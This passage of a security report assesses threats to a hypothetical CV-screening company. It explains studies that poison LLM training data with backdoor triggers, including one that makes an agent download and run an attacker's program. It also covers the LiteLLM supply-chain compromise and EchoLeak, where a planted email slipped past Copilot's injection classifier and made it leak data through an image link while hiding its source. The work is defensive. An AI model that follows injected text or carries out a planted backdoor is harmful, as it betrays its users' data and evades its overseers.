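The new evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same as datasets grow. If success depended on the share of poisoned text instead, an attacker who needed 250 documents against the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 against the largest, and more than 200,000 against a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Adding clean data is therefore a poor defence, and a larger dataset also draws on more websites where someone could plant text.

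Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. A rare trigger phrase probably also helps the attacker, because clean documents almost never contain it and so don't teach the model a different response to it.

The team checked the result with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples a model learns from in one step.

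Fine-tuning is closer to the CV company's situation. Here the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

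By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switch attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights, had a much larger effect than dataset size, and the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 across the rates they tried.

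These results show a mistake in the CV company's threat model, which limits each recruiter's account to a share of the training set. A 1% limit allows an account 10 examples in a set of 1,000, but 1,000 in a set of 100,000. The company should instead limit the number of examples from each account, and count accounts at the same employer together.

### A harmless behaviour in small models

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the poisoned models produced gibberish and did not leak data, and that the largest was far smaller than the leading commercial models. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

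Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier work found backdoors in code and bypasses of safety guardrails harder to plant. It responds that defenders should not be surprised by an attack they thought impossible. It also argues that publication helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It adds that attackers were mainly held back by the difficulty of getting any of their text into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

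The reply is a reasonable case for publishing, but it does not answer the objection. The study also leaves open whether a backdoor would survive the training that developers do after pre-training to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues ran only a simplified test of this. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the language switch to below 30%, and similar training almost removed it from Pythia. But the examples taught the models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a defender would not usually know which behaviour to correct.

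A year later, a team that included two of the same researchers tested a harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when a request mentioned a certain kind of file path. After the clean training, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The two smaller ones did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate as low as 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%, but an attacker who can wait for many users needs only one success.

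This took far more documents, as the 0.1% came to about 500,000 short texts. When the team cut this to 2,500 and used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each and in a single training run. The same trigger had worked for 20% of prompts with the full amount of poison. The team also trained all three model sizes on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data.

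*SilentCall* (2026) separates the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data, for a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed the backdoor. Results were borderline at 750, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and the backdoor became common from about 1,000. This supports the claim about counts, but the threshold is roughly ten times the number of examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for switching languages. Clean data mattered for stealth. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

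Neither follow-up used a model larger than 13 billion parameters, and the evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger, and found that larger models kept less of this bias after fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. An assessor can reasonably assume that extra clean data will not dilute a triggered backdoor, but has no reason to treat 250 documents as either a safe limit or a sufficient number for every behaviour.

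### False medical facts

Poisoned data can also work without a trigger, by teaching a model something false. In January 2025, Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at New York University, and colleagues published a study of this in Nature Medicine. They inserted false medical articles, written by GPT-3.5, into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text. The resulting models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on other medical subjects.

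The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned data. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their main result that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to 4.8% more harmful content. That took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The 4.8% rise is weak support for the headline's claim that the whole model becomes compromised. The poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, which is more worrying for an assessor. Later instruction tuning did not repair them.

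Oermann's team estimated that the same attack on Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so the estimate assumes that success depends on the poisoned articles' share of the training data. The results Souly and colleagues published nine months later don't establish that 2,000 articles would be enough, because false medical claims compete with true ones. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to the 60 topics, and the balance between true and false text on a topic may well matter in a way that it does not for a phrase found nowhere else.

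### Getting poison into the training set

All these experiments began with poison already in the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get it there. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In a simulated attack, 1,000 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

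Wikipedia had a different weakness. Training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could alter an article shortly before its turn, and the snapshot would keep the false version even though editors usually reverse vandalism quickly. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, although bans and limits on editing would reduce the figure in practice. They did not edit any articles themselves, and they found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on the two datasets they checked.

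Graf and colleagues followed planted text all the way through a modern data pipeline. They simulated comments posted under web pages and multiplied the chances of passing each stage. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Posting software could do this, but it would take far more work and be far more conspicuous than "250 documents" suggests. Planting text in advertisements failed completely because the crawlers' plain text did not include it.

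Attackers can poison the documents a model retrieves instead of its training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an experiment in which attacks using five malicious documents per question succeeded more than 90% of the time. Most of the poisoning already visible on the open web may target retrieval. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, and a false report of Donald Trump's death that reached a search engine's AI summary. A search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so the incident doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training data.

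### What a spot check can find

A company might hope to catch poison by reading some of its data. Suppose that a dataset has N documents, K of them poisoned, and that a reviewer reads n at random and recognises poison on sight. The chance of finding at least one poisoned document is

P = 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

With 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, each reading has a chance of 0.0000025 of hitting one. Reading 10,000 documents gives

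P = 1 − (1 − 0.0000025)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025

so the reviewer finds nothing 97.5% of the time. Solving the formula for n gives the number of readings needed for a 95% chance:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000025) ≈ 1.2 million

At one minute per document, this would take one person 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of work. The formula allows the reviewer to draw the same document twice, but that makes almost no difference here. For 95%, n is approximately 3N/K. If K stays near 250 as datasets grow, the number of readings grows in proportion to the dataset, so a billion documents would need about 12 million readings.

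Finding one poisoned document also leaves the others in place. Reading 1.2 million documents would turn up, on average, three of the 250. One may be enough if it reveals the trigger phrase, because a text search can then find the rest. This would work well against the gibberish documents but less well against those of Hu and colleagues, many of which look like ordinary technical notes that mention a rule in passing. A reviewer who recognises only half of the poisoned documents would have to read twice as many documents to find the same number.

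Checking a sample is more practical for the CV company. If a recruiter has planted 100 doctored CVs among 50,000, a reviewer who reads 1,500 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer should see the hiring decision beside each CV, because an odd phrase means little unless it recurs among one recruiter's hires.

### Controls on training data

Provenance records show where each document came from, when, and through which account. They can expose a batch from an unknown source, but they are most useful after someone finds a poisoned example, because the company can then pull everything else from the same source. They fail when the attacker plants data in a source the company trusts. A comment on a respectable news site is recorded under the site's address, and an image on a domain with a new owner is recorded under the same address as before. The CV company would catch more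 by recording which recruiter made each decision than by recording only the employer.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. Comparing hashes reveals data altered after the dataset's makers recorded it, which defeats the expired-domain attack. The same check can reveal a tampered model file or software package. It cannot detect poison that was already there when the makers recorded the hash. Rejecting every file whose hash has changed can also discard a lot of harmless data. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded one dataset of 3.3 million images again after five years, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. Most of the others had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. The makers of six of the ten datasets in the study nevertheless adopted hashes. For Wikipedia,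 the researchers proposed waiting before finalizing a snapshot, so that editors have time to undo vandalism. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Filters can read everything, which people cannot, and should catch random gibberish fairly easily, but false alarms are a problem. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag a million in a dataset of 100 million, to find at most 250 poisoned ones. A company could discard a million documents but could not afford to have people review them. Well-written poison is harder to catch. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested let through planted comments about as often as genuine ones, so they were removing poor pages and had no particular ability to detect poison. Having a language model rewrite the training text, which some developers do to improve quality, removed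 gibberish but left about two-thirds of planted false claims. Even a good filter can miss many documents if an attacker plants enough of them. One that caught 99% of the 500,000 documents used by Hu and colleagues would leave 5,000. Oermann's team instead filtered a model's output, comparing its answers with a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital, reports that this filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

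Trigger tests check the finished model for a backdoor. Ordinary tests are little help, since the backdoored models in Souly and colleagues' experiments performed about as well as clean ones. The CV company could instead set aside some CVs that the model never trains on, score each with and without a suspicious phrase, and look for a jump in the score. Souly and colleagues used the same comparison to measure their attack, but they knew the trigger, while the company would have to guess it. A near guess may not be enough, because their models mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger. The backdoor that responded to file paths was easier to set off, and worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data. The best phrases for the company to test are those that are common among one recruiter's hires and rare elsewhere.

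Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model or its data, which limits the damage after another control has detected a problem. The earlier version may have a hidden problem too. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the models showed almost no sign of the backdoor for roughly the first half of training, although they had already seen about 100 of the documents. A developer who went back to that point and continued with the same data would get the backdoor again. Continuing with clean data weakens a backdoor, but slowly and unpredictably, and Graf and colleagues warn that the remedy for poisoned pre-training may be to train the model again from scratch. For the CV company, that would be its supplier's job. Its own retraining is a much smaller job, provided that it keeps the original base model and every month's data. It can then delete one recruiter's contributions and fine-tune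 again from the base model, which is safer than starting from last month's version if the recruiter has been submitting doctored CVs for a year.

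## The LiteLLM compromise: malicious code in an AI software library

The CV-screening company's data flow diagram shows the base model's weights as the only delivery from an outside supplier. It leaves out the software packages that the company's servers and build machines install, most of them written by people the company has never dealt with. A malicious package runs as a program and can read whatever its host can read, without a model first having to learn anything from it.

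LiteLLM is an open-source Python library, run by the company BerriAI, that lets programmers call more than 100 language models from different suppliers in the same way. Many companies run it as a gateway, a shared server through which all their applications reach those models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. Both versions stole passwords and keys.

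### How the attackers got publishing access

The attack began with Trivy, a security tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its releases, ran Trivy. In late February, someone exploited a misconfigured workflow in the Trivy project to take a privileged access token. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some of the access remained. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

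LiteLLM's pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it installed the malicious one. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two further causes. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner could therefore read those credentials, although it didn't need them.

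Accounts of the last step differ. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages straight to PyPI, while the security company CloudSEK wrote that the poisoned build had published them. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the direct upload and the poisoned build were stages of one attack. The official Python advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also describes a stolen token followed by two uploads. A customer who reviewed LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would not have found the malicious code, because it was only in the published packages.

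### What the two versions did

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so the code ran even if no program used LiteLLM.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* lists what the code collected: login keys for other computers, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the contents of environment variables, where programs often keep their secrets. These secrets included keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The malware encrypted all this and sent it to a day-old web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a backdoor that checked every five minutes for another program to run. It tried to spread to every machine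 in clusters managed by Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Every Python process the malware started launched another copy, which froze the computer of Callum McMahon, of the company FutureSearch. He traced the problem to LiteLLM, which he had never chosen to install; a plugin for his code editor depended on it. After he reported the problem on GitHub, 73 hijacked accounts posted 88 comments there in 102 seconds, and the attackers used a maintainer's account to close the report.

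The maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and most press reports repeat that figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour 19 minutes. PyPI is more credible here, since it carried out the quarantine, and on the maintainers' figure it would have acted before anyone complained. Its download counts point the same way. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which makes 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, yet PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions alone. Over 152 minutes the normal rate gives

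1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000

so the malicious versions made up about 46% of installs. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs simply fetched the newest version.

### Who reported harm

The clearest case is Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In June, it informed its experts in a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the incident had affected their personal information. In the notice, Mercor blames LiteLLM but calls it a "code scanning tool", a description that fits Trivy better. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, a figure Mercor has not confirmed. SC Media reports that contractors sued Mercor and, citing a court document, that Meta paused its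 work with the company.

In August, CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations, reconstructed from files the attackers had captured, and SecurityWeek reported it under the headline *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. CloudSEK cautioned that being on the list did not prove that an organisation had been compromised. SOCRadar then examined 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085 of the organisations had appeared before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions did not yet exist. The remaining 103 could have been exposed first through LiteLLM, and some of the others may have been exposed again through it. The European Commission, which lost about 92 gigabytes of data from a cloud account, and the security company Checkmarx were victims of the Trivy attack, not the LiteLLM attack.

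### Why a model gateway attracts attackers

A company that uses five model suppliers may keep all five keys in its gateway, so one compromised machine exposes every account. Thieves can use the keys to run models at the victim's expense or resell the access. The gateway may also handle the text of every request, including confidential documents.

LiteLLM also runs on build machines, because developers test against it or because another package depends on it. Those machines often hold tokens for publishing software. An attacker who steals one can add malicious code to another package and steal more tokens from its users, which is how TeamPCP got from Trivy to LiteLLM. Snyk observes that the group kept choosing tools that need broad access to work.

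### The second compromise

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key for an internal agent platform, which the company had accidentally put in a public repository in May. Staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used it to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens, redirected the release process to malicious code, and used one engineer's identity to start the release and the other's to approve it.

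PyPI froze the release after 1 hour 43 minutes. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon credentials. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

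### Which controls would have helped

Pinning means naming the exact version of a package to install. A lock file does this for every package a program depends on and records a hash of each. A company whose lock file named LiteLLM 1.82.6 would have been safe in March as long as nobody updated the file on the day of the compromise. Pins also protected LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs. Pinning Trivy to an earlier version would have kept the malicious scanner out of LiteLLM's pipeline.

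Checking a package's hash adds less protection than pinning its version. The attackers published with real credentials, so PyPI listed a correct hash for the malicious package, and Snyk notes that it would have passed strict hash checking. Hashes do protect against a version that changes after a company has chosen it. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version tags of a companion tool, which runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, to malicious code, so builds that specified one of those tags received the malicious code even though the tag's name had not changed.

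PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore packages published in the last few days, and gives three days as an example. Even a one-day wait would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting also delays security fixes, so a company needs a way to let urgent ones through. It also has a free-rider problem, because someone has to install a new package, or at least scan it, before anyone can discover that it is malicious. The March malware was discovered quickly because it crashed people's computers, and a less noticeable version might have gone undetected for more than three days.

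Isolating credentials would have stopped the March attack even with a malicious scanner in the pipeline, because the scanner could not have read a publishing token kept in another environment. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff announced separate environments for tests, scans and publishing, along with short-lived credentials that leave a thief little time to use them. The October attacker got around such protections by stealing an owner's token, which allowed changes to the release process. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office but had relaxed that rule the same week. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

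Users of LiteLLM can isolate credentials too, by keeping cloud and publishing keys off the gateway. The model keys must stay there because the gateway needs them to work, but using separate keys with spending limits would at least limit the charges if they were stolen.

**Limits on outgoing traffic.** A production gateway needs to reach only a short list of model suppliers and internal services. A firewall that allowed only those addresses would have blocked the March malware from sending stolen data to the attackers' domain or fetching further programs. A list of known bad addresses would not have helped, because the domain had been registered only the day before. The control is weaker on build machines, which usually need access to GitHub. SOCRadar reports that when the malware could not reach its own server, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the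 stolen data there.

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components and their versions. With one, a company could have found out within minutes whether it had LiteLLM, though the inventory would not have prevented the March compromise. Many companies could not easily tell, because popular AI frameworks such as DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI could install the library automatically as a dependency. The inventory has to record what each build actually installed. An entry for "LiteLLM, any version" does not show whether a machine fetched 1.82.8 that morning, and build machines that exist for a few minutes leave little else to check. Most inventories also omit the tools used to build the product, so LiteLLM's own might not have listed Trivy.

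The two main inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have added fields for AI models and datasets. The CV company could record the base model's exact version, its file hash, the data used in each monthly retraining and the model that resulted. If the base model turned out to be malicious, the company would know which employers' rankings it had influenced.

### Model files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can run a program if the model is saved in certain formats. The best-known of these is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order. Some of these instructions fetch a function from an installed library and call it. An ordinary model file uses them to rebuild its arrays of weights, but a malicious one can call a function that runs system commands. The commands run during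 loading, before anyone has given the model an input, and the model may then work normally. Python's documentation warns programmers to unpickle only data they trust.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of models, developed safetensors to avoid this. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest is plain numbers, so the loader has no instructions to carry out. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reviewed the software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

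*PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Hugging Face also hosts malicious files, though nobody has a firm count. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models with harmful code, including one that gave a remote party control of the computer that loaded it. Some may have been researchers' experiments. Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's models, had flagged about 51,700 of them by April 2025, but its category of "unsafe or suspicious" issues covers much more than proven attacks.

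Most scanners look for calls to functions on a list of dangerous ones, so they miss any dangerous function that isn't listed. They can also read a file differently from Python. In 2025, ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had failed to flag. The files were damaged, which made Picklescan stop with an error, but Python ran the harmful instructions before it reached the damage. Hugging Face removed the models, and Picklescan's developers fixed the fault.

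Allowing only known harmless functions is safer than banning known harmful ones. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, made this its default in January 2025, but researchers soon found a flaw in earlier versions that let files bypass the restriction. Strict loading also blocks legitimate models, and Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of the popular pickle models would not load under such policies. Their tool works out which functions each library needs. It blocked every malicious file in their collection and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones.

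The CV company can avoid most of this by accepting base models only in safetensors. If a supplier offers only pickle, someone has to load the file once to convert it, preferably on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network connection. The company should also refuse to run Python code that comes with a model. Some models on Hugging Face require such code, and safetensors doesn't restrict it. A safetensors file can also contain poisoned weights, so the company would still have to test the model for backdoors.

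## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have let an outsider steal a company's information by sending one employee an email with no attachment or malicious code. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM, by contrast, had to get their own program onto other people's machines. Copilot answers employees' questions about their work by searching the emails, files and Teams chats that the person asking can open, then passing whatever looks relevant to a language model. This is ordinary retrieval, but anyone can add a document to the collection by emailing an employee.

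Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public register of vulnerabilities. The main account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, by the lab's head, Ravia (2025). Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the published material in *EchoLeak* but did not reproduce the attack.

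### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Before Copilot's main model could read incoming text, Microsoft screened it with a classifier, a model meant to detect prompt injection. The researchers got past the classifier by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia says this is easy to do because there are too few realistic attacks to train such classifiers on. More examples might not help much, because office email is full of legitimate requests to collect information and pass it on. The failure was at the boundary between the internet and the material Copilot may search.

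The retrieval step then had to select the email when the employee asked Copilot about something else. A typical retrieval system splits documents into passages, turns each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, and fetches the passages closest in meaning to the question. The researchers sent a long email that touched on many workplace subjects, so that its passages would match many different questions. They didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but this method was enough to get the email retrieved in their test. Retrieval didn't depend on who had written a passage, so a stranger's text ended up in the same input as the company's documents.

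The model followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive information in its input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The model had no internal boundary to prevent this. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged one to open files for it.

Copilot's answer now contained an image whose web address included the stolen information. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some of the link and image notations that the display software accepts. The researchers chose an image because a browser fetches images automatically, whereas a user has to click a link. The filter failed at the boundary between a model's output and whatever acts on it, which the CV company nearly left off its diagram.

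The last barrier was the page's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. Because the policy checked only the first destination, the browser could send its request to the Teams service, which then passed the data to the attacker's server.

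The email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most something like a broken image. "Zero-click" means the employee never has to open the email or click on anything, but they do have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The attacker could then take anything in the model's input, including the earlier conversation and the documents fetched for the answer.

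### Severity and aftermath

The flaw's score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, makes it critical. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed it had affected no customers. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because any stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

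As far as Ravia knows, customers could not have prevented the attack by changing an administrator's setting. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options for customers to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

Reddy and Gujral also write that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak, which is an overstatement. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 earlier cases in which researchers found similar leaks, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia's claim to be first is narrower and easier to defend. He says that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at hostile content, or could extract only a very limited range of data.

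### The three conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, a programmer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection", argues that a system can leak data in this way when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but each option leaves a different threat and has a different drawback for users. The scores below are illustrative judgements on the CV company's scale, where the original threat would score 4 × 5 = 20.

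| Condition removed | What an attacker can still do | What users lose | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Make the assistant give false answers about outside messages | Answers about their own company's work | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Attack from an employee's account, or get text into an internal file | Answers that draw on customers' and suppliers' emails | 2 × 5 = 10 |
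| A way to send data out | Mislead employees about internal matters, or hide something from them | Outside images, live links and some web lookups | 4 × 3 = 12 |

Stopping data from getting out leaves the highest score of the three remedies, but it's the one vendors usually choose, and Willison generally considers it the easiest. Users need images in a chat window less than they need their files. However, the other two conditions remain, so anyone who finds another way to get data out has a working attack again.

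Removing untrusted content is hard because outside text gets into internal files, as when a recruiter saves a stranger's CV to a shared folder. Reddy and Gujral are inconsistent about this remedy. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails for questions about internal projects, yet in their table of defences they mark an internal-only default as failing to stop the leak. They also describe the table's ratings as theoretical but refer to "our tests" in the text beside it. Since the paper reports no experiments, an assessor should treat the table as a list of ideas.

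The CV-screening system meets the first two conditions, and the dashboard could supply the third. The company's control against harmful links, which is to show summaries as plain text, also keeps the dashboard from loading images, so it would stop a leak like EchoLeak's. The company had not listed this threat.

### Filters and trained refusal

Filters, training and labels on untrusted text are meant to keep the model from following injected instructions. They can be used with almost any assistant and, apart from false alarms, reduce its usefulness little.

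None comes with a guarantee. David C advises against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and recommends caution about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security. If an attacker sends 20 differently worded emails and the filter catches each with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one gets through is

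1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

assuming the attempts are independent. A filter that catches 99% would let at least one through 18% of the time. That is still a useful reduction when the worst outcome is a bad summary, but it is a poor basis for giving an assistant access to confidential files.

### Designs that limit what injected text can do

The alternative is to assume that prompt injections will sometimes work, and to build the surrounding software so that they do little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to follow this rule, each of which limits what the agent can do.

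| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Almost nothing, because the model reads no outside text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
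| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools; another, without tools, reads outside text and returns values that the first never sees | Change those values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, which then runs on the outside data | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, but not the wording of the answer |

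The last pattern is for cases where the user is the attacker or has pasted in hostile text. The paper argues from ten worked examples rather than measurements. For an email and calendar assistant, it finds that planning first would barely limit what the assistant can do in most uses, because the choice of actions seldom needs to depend on what a stranger wrote. But if the user asks for a reply to a hostile email, hidden text in that email could still make the assistant look up extra information and conceal it in the reply.

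CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to close that gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their manager. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and sends them to the manager's address. A second model, which has no access to tools, does the formatting. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against security rules.

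A malicious calendar entry can therefore garble the message, but it cannot add a step to the program. If the task takes the recipient's address from an untrusted document, an attacker might substitute their own. The rules would then block the message because the new recipient has no right to read the schedule. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, separating the two models protects the plan, and the records protect the data that moves through it.

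The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents in which some of the data contains attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, or about one-twelfth fewer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the security result as eliminating nearly all the attacks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares CaMeL with three simpler defences on the same test: switching off tools that a task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. CaMeL was much more secure than any of them, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. According to the paper, this loss should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But it could be larger in an office than in AgentDojo, because someone has to write rules about who may read what,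 and few companies have clearly worked that out.

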